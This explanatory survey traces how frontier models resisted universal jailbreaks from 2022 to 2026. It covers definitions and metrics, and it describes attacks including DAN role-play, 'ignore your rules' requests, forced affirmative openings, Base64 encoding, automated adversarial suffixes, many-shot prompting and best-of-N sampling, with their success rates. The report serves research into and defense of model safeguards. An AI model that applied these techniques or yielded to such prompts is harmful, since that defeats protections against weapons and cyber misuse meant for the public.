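# Resistance to universal jailbreaks in frontier AI models since 2022

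## What is a universal jailbreak, and how is resistance to it measured?

A jailbreak is any input or series of inputs that makes an AI system give help its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most or all of a class of requests the developer wants the model to refuse, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. Users began trading jailbreaks soon after chat models reached a mass public in late 2022, and developers have worked to block them ever since. Jailbreaks matter more as frontier models, the most capable of their day, gain knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. A developer that cannot stop them may have to hold such a model back. In its announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties the release of models with dangerous scientific knowledge to safeguards that keep the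 risk acceptable.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. At that stage it does not tend to refuse anything, and will continue a question about explosives as readily as a recipe for soup. It learns to refuse in later training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and the training pushes the model toward outputs that earn high ratings, such as refusals of dangerous requests. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as well established but imperfect. Developers then add adversarial training, in which they write attacks that draw out harmful answers and train the model to refuse those as well.

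Refusal training does not reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Some developers try to filter that knowledge out of the training data beforehand, though Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure of catching all of it in such large datasets. Refusal training teaches the model something closer to a habit, using examples that cannot cover every way of phrasing a request. A jailbreak is a request phrased in a way that the habit does not cover. Common kinds include role-play, ciphers, very long prompts and replacing an alarming word with an innocent one.

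Developers therefore put other safeguards around the model. A classifier is a separate model or detector that reads inputs, outputs or the model's internal signals and blocks whatever it scores as harmful. Developers also monitor for patterns of misuse after the fact and use account controls to block the users responsible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine these safeguards, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

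### Why universality matters

Most jailbreaks work only on particular requests or in particular circumstances. Xander Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. His *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) distinguishes a one-off jailbreak, where a model says something toxic, from a universal jailbreak, which is a recipe that keeps producing harmful and accurate information. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak only unlocks requests that a classifier blocked as a precaution and that were probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

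The case for worrying mainly about universal jailbreaks is that a non-expert would need help with many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one would be of little use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's announcement, argues that non-experts need reliable answers because they cannot check scientific claims themselves. It adds that they need such answers to nearly every question their project raises, with specific details rather than textbook generalities.

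The paper makes a rough estimate of this effect with a toy model of a 50-step project in which every step must succeed. An attacker completes each step with probability 0.95 given full help from an unguarded model, 0.5 given half the detail, and 0.05 given less than that. With full help throughout, the chance of finishing is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The best participant in Anthropic's first bounty program, pooling every attack they submitted, got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If we credit that participant with full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the other 40%, the average chance of success per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of finishing is 0.77^50, or about two in a million. This direct calculation gives a reduction of around 36,000-fold, while the paper, which samples from the model, reports a median of 100,000-fold. On these assumptions,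 an attacker whose jailbreak unlocks only one step has a negligible chance of finishing.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Real steps are not independent, and Sharma and colleagues concede that a novice can often recover from a bad answer by asking again. Information on some steps is available in any library, so 0.05 looks too low for those. A patient attacker can also collect narrow jailbreaks, one per obstacle, until together they serve the same purpose as a universal one. The exponential decay is arithmetically sound, but Sharma and colleagues present the figure of 100,000 only as an illustration.

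Not every kind of harm takes many steps. A single undiscovered flaw in widely used software can be very useful to an attacker. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks therefore treats universality, which it calls breadth, as one of four axes. The others are how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into a running attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. Reviewers may raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique if one of its outputs is dangerous enough on its own.

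### Three working definitions

"Most or all of a class of requests" leaves room for interpretation, and testers have filled it differently.

In its first bounty program, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues report that nobody succeeded. To judge detail, the researchers collected answers from a version of the model without safety training and turned them into a checklist for each question. An answer passed if it scored at least half of that version's average. The researchers also analyzed the results against a stricter standard, which required detail similar to that version's answers. Long, rambling answers could gain points on the checklist through volume alone, and the most successful participants exploited this weakness.

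To count as universal, a jailbreak must get answers to all the test questions with a single method. In a public demonstration run by Anthropic, four entrants got through all eight questions. The company judged one method universal and another borderline, partly because the borderline method needed substantial changes from question to question.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines universal jailbreaks as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests and reliably extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The definition does not quantify "a range" or "close". Its distinctive requirement is accuracy, since fluent but wrong instructions help no one. AISI does not always apply this requirement: its comparison of two leading systems released six months apart measures compliance,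 meaning whether the model answers. AISI warns in a caption that compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice.

FAR.AI, a research organization that tests models from several developers, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the 72 requests in one domain, such as biology or cybersecurity (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The methods section gives the threshold as "at least 75%", a difference of one request. Three automated graders must agree that an answer complies, stays on topic and contains enough of the harmful content. The graders do not check whether the answer is correct. Timm and colleagues justify this with recent research suggesting that jailbreaking no longer degrades the answers of the most capable models, which would make compliance a fair stand-in for accuracy.

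The graders also missed 23.6% of the successes that human labelers identified. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fall below the threshold, so FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

An invented example shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose a tester has 72 biology requests, ten of which are also bounty questions. An attack gets detailed answers to 60 of the 72, including nine of the ten bounty questions. Experts find 62% of the attack's answers accurate, compared with 90% for the same model without safeguards.

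| Requirement | Invented result | Universal? |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers to all ten bounty questions | 9 of 10 | No |
| Accuracy close to an unguarded model's | 62% against 90% | No |
| More than 75% of the domain's requests | 60 of 72, or 83% | Yes |

A small change in the results would reverse two of the verdicts. If the attack had answered the tenth bounty question but ten fewer of the other questions, it would have passed the bounty's test and failed FAR.AI's, with 51 of 72 answered. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore means little without knowing which threshold the testers used and how hard they tried to meet it.

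### Four yardsticks

The most common measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack obtains the forbidden help. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons use rates that aren't comparable. A rate estimates a probability that depends on the model but also on which requests the testers draw, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries. The number of tries can outweigh every other factor. If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each independent try, its success rate is 10% with one try and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with ten.

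The choice of attacks matters as much. Sharma and colleagues report that attacks got past the safety training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no classifiers in place, 14% of the time in one test and 86% of the time in another. For the lower figure, they sampled prompts from the bounty, where participants had often altered the question so much that even a model with no safety training gave a passing answer only 16% of the time. For the higher figure, they first discarded any prompt that failed on an unguarded model. The two tests also used different releases of the model and different grading rules. Both figures are correct for their own tests, but neither is a general attack success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

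Expert hours, the time a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak, are closer to what a defender wants to know, but Davies, whose team relies on them, called the time taken "a pretty rough metric". Hours depend on who is attacking and what they already know. One of AISI's attacks took ten minutes because a publicly known technique still worked. Attackers also improve, so seven hours of work in 2025 is not equivalent to seven hours in 2023. When AISI tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, it warned that the time its testers had spent did not measure the model's relative robustness, because they had been adapting their methods to a new kind of task. Anthropic printed AISI's statement in the model's system card, the technical document published with a release.

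Participants in the first bounty spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) without finding a universal jailbreak. The estimate came from usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports. It averages about 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants, and many of those hours must have gone on rediscovering the same dead ends. The total therefore does not show that one expert could work for 4,720 hours and fail.

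Dollars allow comparison across models that different people attack. Timm and colleagues build their figure roughly as follows:

*cost of one universal jailbreak ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate*

The hypothetical attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the remaining candidates on about a hundred more requests to confirm that they are reliable. A correction raises the estimate when the successful candidates are nearly identical, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

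The price per attempt includes only what the developer charges to process the text, so a model with higher charges will look better defended. It excludes wages, the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the cost of replacing banned accounts. The estimate also depends on the assumed attacker. For Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the median cost across domains is $164 with the eight-request screen and $925 without it, though the ranking of models stays the same. Where the testers found no universal jailbreak, the published figure is a statistical lower bound that depends on how many candidates they tried. They tried only static attacks, which are fixed in advance. Adaptive attacks, which an attacker or a program repeatedly revises based on the target's responses, cost more to run but tend to work better against the strongest defenses.

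The number of queries is easy to count and indicates how many chances a defender had to notice the attack, but it is a poor measure of human effort. By June 2026, a public bounty on safeguards like those of Fable 5 had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of human effort. A program could send as many with little supervision. Counting queries to the target also leaves out preparation on another model, where an attacker can refine a method without the defender seeing. Ten thousand queries from a single account might trigger a ban long before the attack worked, but might not if they were spread across many accounts.

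None of the four measures counts false positives (harmless requests wrongly blocked), so a system that refused every request would score perfectly. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the prototype in Anthropic's first bounty would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A resistance figure should therefore be reported with a false-positive rate.

### The model and the system around it

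Any of these measures can be applied to either model-level or system-level resistance. Model-level resistance is how well the model withstands jailbreaks through its own training, with outside filters removed. System-level resistance is how well the deployed product withstands them with every safeguard in place.

Claude Fable 5 illustrates the difference because Anthropic also offers the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to selected organizations as Claude Mythos 5. On a test of plainly harmful requests with no added instructions, the two gave harmless responses 96.9% and 97.1% of the time. On a software exploitation benchmark, by contrast, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 with safeguards off gained full control of the target program in more than half of the test environments, while Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. Neither test involved jailbreaks, but together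 they show that safeguards outside the model's own training can change a product's behavior greatly in one subject and very little in another.

Outside testers usually reach a commercial model only through its developer's interface, so they test the whole system and cannot easily tell which layer of safeguards stopped them. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, safeguards outside the model offer little protection because the user can switch them off. The UK AI Security Institute says basic techniques also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals.

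### Three hypotheses

The distinction between model and system matters because it separates explanations that would otherwise look alike from outside.

The alignment hypothesis is that resistance rises because the models themselves are better aligned, meaning that their own behavior in ordinary use more closely matches what their developers and users intend. Davies recalls a related expectation from earlier years, that smarter models would understand when someone was trying to trick them. If the alignment hypothesis is right, model-level resistance should rise from one generation to the next across many kinds of misuse, including those for which nobody built a special filter. This is not certain, because a model can behave very well with ordinary users and still give in to a determined attacker.

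According to the engineering hypothesis, resistance comes from separate work on classifiers, monitoring, targeted training against known attacks, and teams that find and patch jailbreaks. If so, resistance should be high in categories where a developer has invested money and staff, low in neighboring categories where it has not, and much lower once someone removes the filters. If a developer improves both its models and its filters in the same year, resistance will rise in a way that fits both hypotheses. Testing the models and filters separately is therefore more informative than measuring their combined resistance again.

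According to the lag hypothesis, defenses improve but attackers keep up, so they still find a universal jailbreak for each new system while the capabilities behind the safeguards grow. This is compatible with the engineering hypothesis, since filters could account for every gain so far and defenders could still be behind. Davies credits targeted investment for the progress and also expects attackers to respond with increasingly sophisticated methods.

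## How easily did the models of 2022 to 2024 break?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users started trying to get around its rules at once. Getahun (2023) recalls in *Breaking ChatGPT* that users of the earliest versions could simply ask the chatbot to ignore its rules. They soon moved on to role-play. The best-known persona was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which Neowin, a technology news site, traces to Reddit users in December 2022. The prompt told ChatGPT to play a different chatbot, one not bound by OpenAI's rules, and to stay in character. One widely copied version gave the character a stock of points and deducted some for each refusal.

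Much of this was mischief. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes a 22-year-old student whose DAN persona got ChatGPT to give an opinion on Hitler, which it would normally decline to do. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that jailbreaking was a hobby for some users. But the same prompts also worked on serious requests.

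### The prompts people shared

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts. Nearly four in five of those accounts posted only one jailbreak. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

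The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families. Families with fewer than nine prompts circulated for 42 days on average, and larger ones for 208. DAN and its close variants lasted from 8 January to 11 October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's patches ended their use. The public record probably understates how long some prompts survived. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their prompts elsewhere, to avoid detection, and that family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

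Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven largest families and tried them on 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Averages over all 13 areas are hard to interpret because the areas include legal and financial advice, which the models often gave anyway. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of all the questions without a jailbreak. The results for illegal activity are clearer. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of those questions without a jailbreak, 52% with an average jailbreak and 100% with the best one. For GPT-4 the figures were 1%, 54% and 100%.

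Several of these prompts were universal by any standard based on compliance. Fifteen of the 55 succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, well above FAR.AI's 75% threshold, and five did so on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most people had written their prompts for ChatGPT, but the best prompts also succeeded at least 90% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and on three open-weight models. Shen and colleagues checked whether a response answered the question, but not whether the answer was correct.

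OpenAI did respond. The researchers repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

As the first column shows, the November version was no more likely than the March version to refuse a plainly worded forbidden question, so OpenAI had not changed the model's general willingness to help with such things. The November version also refused to answer "what is the result of 1 + 1" when the question was placed inside one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The safeguard seems to have reacted to the jailbreak prompt regardless of the question inside it. It was also brittle, since random typos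 in a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

The model's resistance to known attacks rose sharply in five months while its treatment of ordinary requests stayed the same, which is early and unusually clear evidence for the engineering hypothesis. External filters that developers could add were less effective. OpenAI's moderation service lowered the average attack success rate by nine percentage points, and two other companies' tools lowered it by three and two points.

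### Why refusal training failed

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why a model that refuses a question may answer it when asked to play the persona "DAN". Researchers still use both explanations. For example, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes them as its starting point.

Wei and colleagues called the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set the first two aims against the third. Their example is a mild request for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, which GPT-4 refuses. The attacker then asks GPT-4 to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's". The instruction looks harmless, and training has rewarded the model for following harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun that way,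 a refusal is a very unlikely continuation, so the model goes on to answer. This trick worked on GPT-4 for 22% of the researchers' test requests, but for only 6% when the opening was a neutral "Hello!".

The second cause, mismatched generalization, is that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in English but answered it when it was encoded in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits. The model had presumably learned to read Base64 from web documents in its first stage of training. Its later safety training probably included few or no Base64 requests, so it hadn't learned to refuse them.

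Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own red-teaming. Simple tricks worked on a minority of requests, while combinations worked far more often. One combination got answers to 94% of the requests from GPT-4 and 81% from Claude v1.3. On 317 new requests, it got answers to 93% and 87%. They also report that for each model and each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked. That result allows 28 tries at each request, so the single combination's success rate is better evidence of a universal jailbreak.

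Claude v1.3 showed the same pattern as the patched GPT-3.5. A popular role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 never succeeded with Claude, which Anthropic appears to have trained specifically against harmful role-play. Claude refused even a harmless control request under that prompt. It remained vulnerable to the encoding and combination attacks, which Anthropic had apparently not trained it to resist.

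Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would fix neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, so they can arise at any size. Mismatched generalization could get worse, because a more capable model can process more formats in which a request can be hidden. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly resisted the Base64 attack because it could not decode Base64, whereas the more capable GPT-4 could and often complied. This counts against the early hope, which Davies recalled, that smarter models would recognize tricks. The result also led Wei and colleagues to argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode.

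The evidence for both causes is indirect because OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed their safety training in detail. The argument rules out scale alone as a solution, but a developer can also extend safety training to cover encodings and personas.

### An attack written by a program

All these jailbreaks took human ingenuity. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., July 2023) described a program that automated the work. It searched for a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text that users could add to a harmful request to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search needed access to a model's internals, so the researchers ran it on open-weight models. To keep the suffix from depending on one request or one model, they optimized it on 25 requests and up to four models at once. They then tested the resulting suffixes,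 unchanged, with 388 new requests on commercial models whose internals they could not see.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Three suffixes joined | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

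The last column is closest to the paper's headline figures, but it allows the attacker up to four different suffixes per request. (For PaLM 2, the researchers also counted a success if any of eight sampled replies complied.) By a 75% threshold, only the joined suffix on GPT-3.5 would count as universal. The best handwritten prompts of 2023 were stronger than this. The new findings were that a program could produce such strings in quantity, and that a string built entirely on free models worked at all on products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of the researchers also reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got it to comply with nearly all of them.

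The newer models in the table resisted the attacks better than their predecessors. GPT-4 did somewhat better and Claude 2 far better, but Zou and colleagues warned against reading much into this. The main open model in their search was Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and attacks tend to transfer best between a model and its imitators. That could explain why the GPT models fared badly, and it makes Claude 2's result weak evidence of how it would withstand an attack built on an imitation of Claude. The researchers also saw signs of a content filter in Claude's chat interface, though not in its interface for programmers. With a little manual preparation before the suffix, they got at least one harmful answer from Claude 2 as well.

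### The UK government's test in May 2024

A year later the leading models were still easy to break. In May 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published tests of five large language models already in public use, identified only by color, and gave jailbreak results for four of them. The testers built one attack for each model, either a fixed template or a short procedure that another model could carry out automatically. They tuned each attack on one set of questions and measured it on another. The questions came from a public benchmark and a private set about dangerous capabilities.

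Every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. One model answered 28% of the private questions without any attack.

AISI's test comes closest of any from this period to meeting the accuracy requirement in AISI's later definition of a universal jailbreak. The testers could not mark the harmful answers as right or wrong, so they checked whether the attacks made the models worse at harmless questions on similar subjects, and found no substantial drop. The same models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training, so a jailbroken answer could well have been useful. Allowing five attempts makes the attacks look more effective, but they were deliberately basic, and AISI did not need newer methods such as many-shot jailbreaking, which relies on very long prompts.

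### Which of these attacks still work in 2026?

By the middle of 2024, a person with no technical training could copy a universal jailbreak from a public website for free, and could often reuse it on another company's model. Those prompts are nearly useless on the best-defended models of 2026. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested six static methods, most of which Wei and colleagues would have recognized: Base64, simple ciphers, splitting a request into pieces, planted examples, DAN-style role-play and requests posed as encyclopedia articles. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, these methods succeeded 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. In 2023, Base64 alone had worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The two studies used different requests and judges, but no plausible difference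 in grading explains a gap that large.

Suffixes have also lost most of their ability to transfer to other models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that suffixes built on a small open Qwen model had success rates below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their success rates were still above 20% on larger Qwen models. The experiment tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so it is only indirect evidence about chat jailbreaks.

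The ideas behind the early attacks have lasted better than the prompts. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers. A familiar encoding no longer works on its own, but experts still encode their requests and often combine several techniques, much as Wei and colleagues did in 2023.

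Persuasive framing, a descendant of role-play, also still works on some requests. Franco had an uncensored model rewrite each harmful request using appeals to authority, hypothetical scenarios and similar devices. A single rewrite succeeded 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on the later Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that each release resists better than the one before. An adaptive attack succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of requests, depending on the model. Fable 5 did best against it largely because it returned no answer to 44% of the prompts in the persuasion and adaptive tests combined. When it did answer the adaptive attack, it complied about as often as Opus 4.8, roughly one time in ten.

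Both attacks write a new prompt for every request, so a success rate of 8% means that a program can cheaply find many narrow jailbreaks. This is a weakness, but it differs from the single reusable prompt that anyone could copy in 2023. Whether such a prompt still exists depends on the developer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July 2026 FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply.

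## Why do some attacks grow stronger with longer prompts and more attempts?

Most jailbreaks of 2023 were short prompts built around a clever idea. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., April 2024), by a team led by Anthropic researchers, described an attack that depends mainly on length. The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the question they want answered at the end. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with five such examples but worked consistently with 256.

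The attack became practical when developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023, the typical window held about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). A year later, some models accepted a million or more.

### Learning from the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given a few French words with their English translations, for instance, it will translate the next one. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the many-shot attack uses it to overcome refusal training. Each invented exchange in the prompt is another example of an assistant answering harmful questions, and with enough examples, the pattern outweighs the model's training to refuse.

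Two findings support this account. Anil and colleagues found that as the number of examples grows, models improve at harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, along the same kind of curve as for the jailbreak. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that as the number of harmful examples rose, models' internal representation of the final question drifted away from the region associated with refusal, much as it might if someone had retrained the model on those examples.

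Anil and colleagues tested five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five give the undesirable answers. This is weak evidence about misuse because those answers don't help anyone cause harm. The tests with harmful requests, which used Claude 2.0, are more relevant. The share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens, and a prompt with 205 examples succeeded on 61% of requests in the deception category. An automated classifier judged whether the model had refused, so these figures show how often it complied but not whether its replies were accurate.

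An attacker who wants help with a weapon may not have correct answers about weapons to use as examples, so the researchers tried examples on other subjects. When the target questions were about deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. The researchers concluded that a long and varied enough prompt could become a universal jailbreak. The basic attack required API access, because consumer chat products do not let users insert invented replies from the assistant.

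### The power law

The strength of the attack follows a simple formula:

*−log(probability of a harmful reply) ≈ C × n^(−α)*

Here n is the number of examples. C sets how unlikely a harmful reply is with one example, and α sets how quickly that reply becomes more likely as examples are added. The relation is a straight line when both axes use logarithmic scales. C determines the line's height, which the paper calls the intercept, and α determines its slope.

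The table below uses invented values. The second column uses C = 4 and α = 0.5, and each of the other two columns changes one of these values.

| Examples | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C doubled to 8 | α cut to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 7% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 14% |

An attacker can offset a doubling of C by using four times as many examples, such as 64 instead of 16 to reach a 37% probability of a harmful reply. Testers who try only one example would miss this, because they would see the probability fall more than fiftyfold. Cutting α doesn't change the probability for a one-example prompt, but the attacker would then need about a million examples to reach 37%.

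Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised training and reinforcement learning changed C but barely changed α. Training aimed at this attack had the same result. They taught models to respond harmlessly to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples and tested them with up to 30. Single harmful questions became much less likely to succeed, but additional examples eroded the resistance about as fast as before. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

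*Many-shot Jailbreaking* concedes that a higher intercept might protect a model with a short context window, because the attacker could run out of room before the attack worked. But windows grew about 250-fold in a year, and with an exponent of α = 0.5, the constant C, which sets the intercept, would have to rise almost sixteenfold to offset that. Attackers can also lower the intercept by adding a second technique. When the researchers combined the many-shot attack with an instruction that set the model's objectives against each other, a technique from Wei and colleagues, harmful replies became more likely at every prompt length they tested.

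The full formula adds a constant, K, that could cap the attack. If K were 3, the probability could never exceed about 5%, however long the prompt. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in K during training. The percentages in the table simplify their actual measurement, the probability of particular test replies averaged on a logarithmic scale. The formula describes how that probability rises as the prompt gets longer, and does not directly predict an attack success rate.

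Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a higher α and so needed fewer examples. With C = 4, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 would cut the number needed to reach 37% from 16 to about six. Larger models are often better at learning from a prompt, including a harmful one. Wei and colleagues had found the same problem with encoded requests, where a more capable model could read more encodings.

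In one test, changing the prompt before the model read it worked much better than training. Adding examples of refusals reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while adding a written warning before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. The test used a fixed attack that nobody had adapted to the warning, and the harm such warnings might do to ordinary use had not yet been measured. The result still fits the engineering hypothesis, because a simple measure outside the model achieved a reduction that further training had not.

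### Many attempts instead of many examples

An attacker can also keep the prompt short and send many versions of it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that makes random superficial changes to a request, such as odd capitalization, and sends each version to the model until one gets a harmful answer. They tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. The program succeeded on 41% with up to 100 attempts per request, and on 78% with up to 10,000. Against GPT-4o, the success rates were 50% and 89%, and running the 100-attempt version cost $9.

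The success rate follows nearly the same formula as before, with the number of attempts in place of the number of examples. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply an exponent of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the negative logarithm of the success rate. If that continued, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of requests. Hughes and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on text prompts, using only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the results at 10,000, and their average error was 4.4 percentage points.

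However, the two attacks grow stronger for different reasons. Each example in a many-shot attack changes how the model treats the final question, whereas repeated sampling simply gives the attacker more chances to succeed. If a request has probability *p* of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) trace the slower power-law curve to differences between requests.

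In another invented example, a test contains equal numbers of four kinds of request, with success probabilities per attempt of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Attempts | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

The success rate for each kind of request rises quickly once the number of attempts is large enough. The average rises slowly because each tenfold increase in attempts brings only the next kind within reach. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law when the per-attempt success rates of very hard requests follow a particular distribution near zero, and they found roughly that distribution in the data of Hughes and colleagues. The exception was a small Llama 3 model. The program jailbroke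 it on every request, so no very hard requests slowed the increase, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law. They appear to grow faster at high numbers of attempts, but this could come from the limited size of the test sets. Hughes and colleagues suggest that enough attempts may jailbreak any request, but this goes beyond their data, because no finite test can distinguish a request with a one-in-a-million chance of success from one that will never succeed.

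It is debatable whether repeated sampling is a universal jailbreak. The same program can be used for different questions, and its 78% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10,000 attempts would pass a 75% threshold, although the graders accepted incomplete answers. The prompts it finds are less reusable. A successful prompt worked 46% of the time on average when sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet again, and about 30% of the time across the text models. Each new question also requires its own search.

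Repeated attempts also give an unreliable grader more chances to mistake a failure for a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes sending unchanged requests many times. A check that looked only for refusal phrases found at least one success for 100% of the requests, while a stricter automated judge found one for 50% and an informal manual review for 42%.

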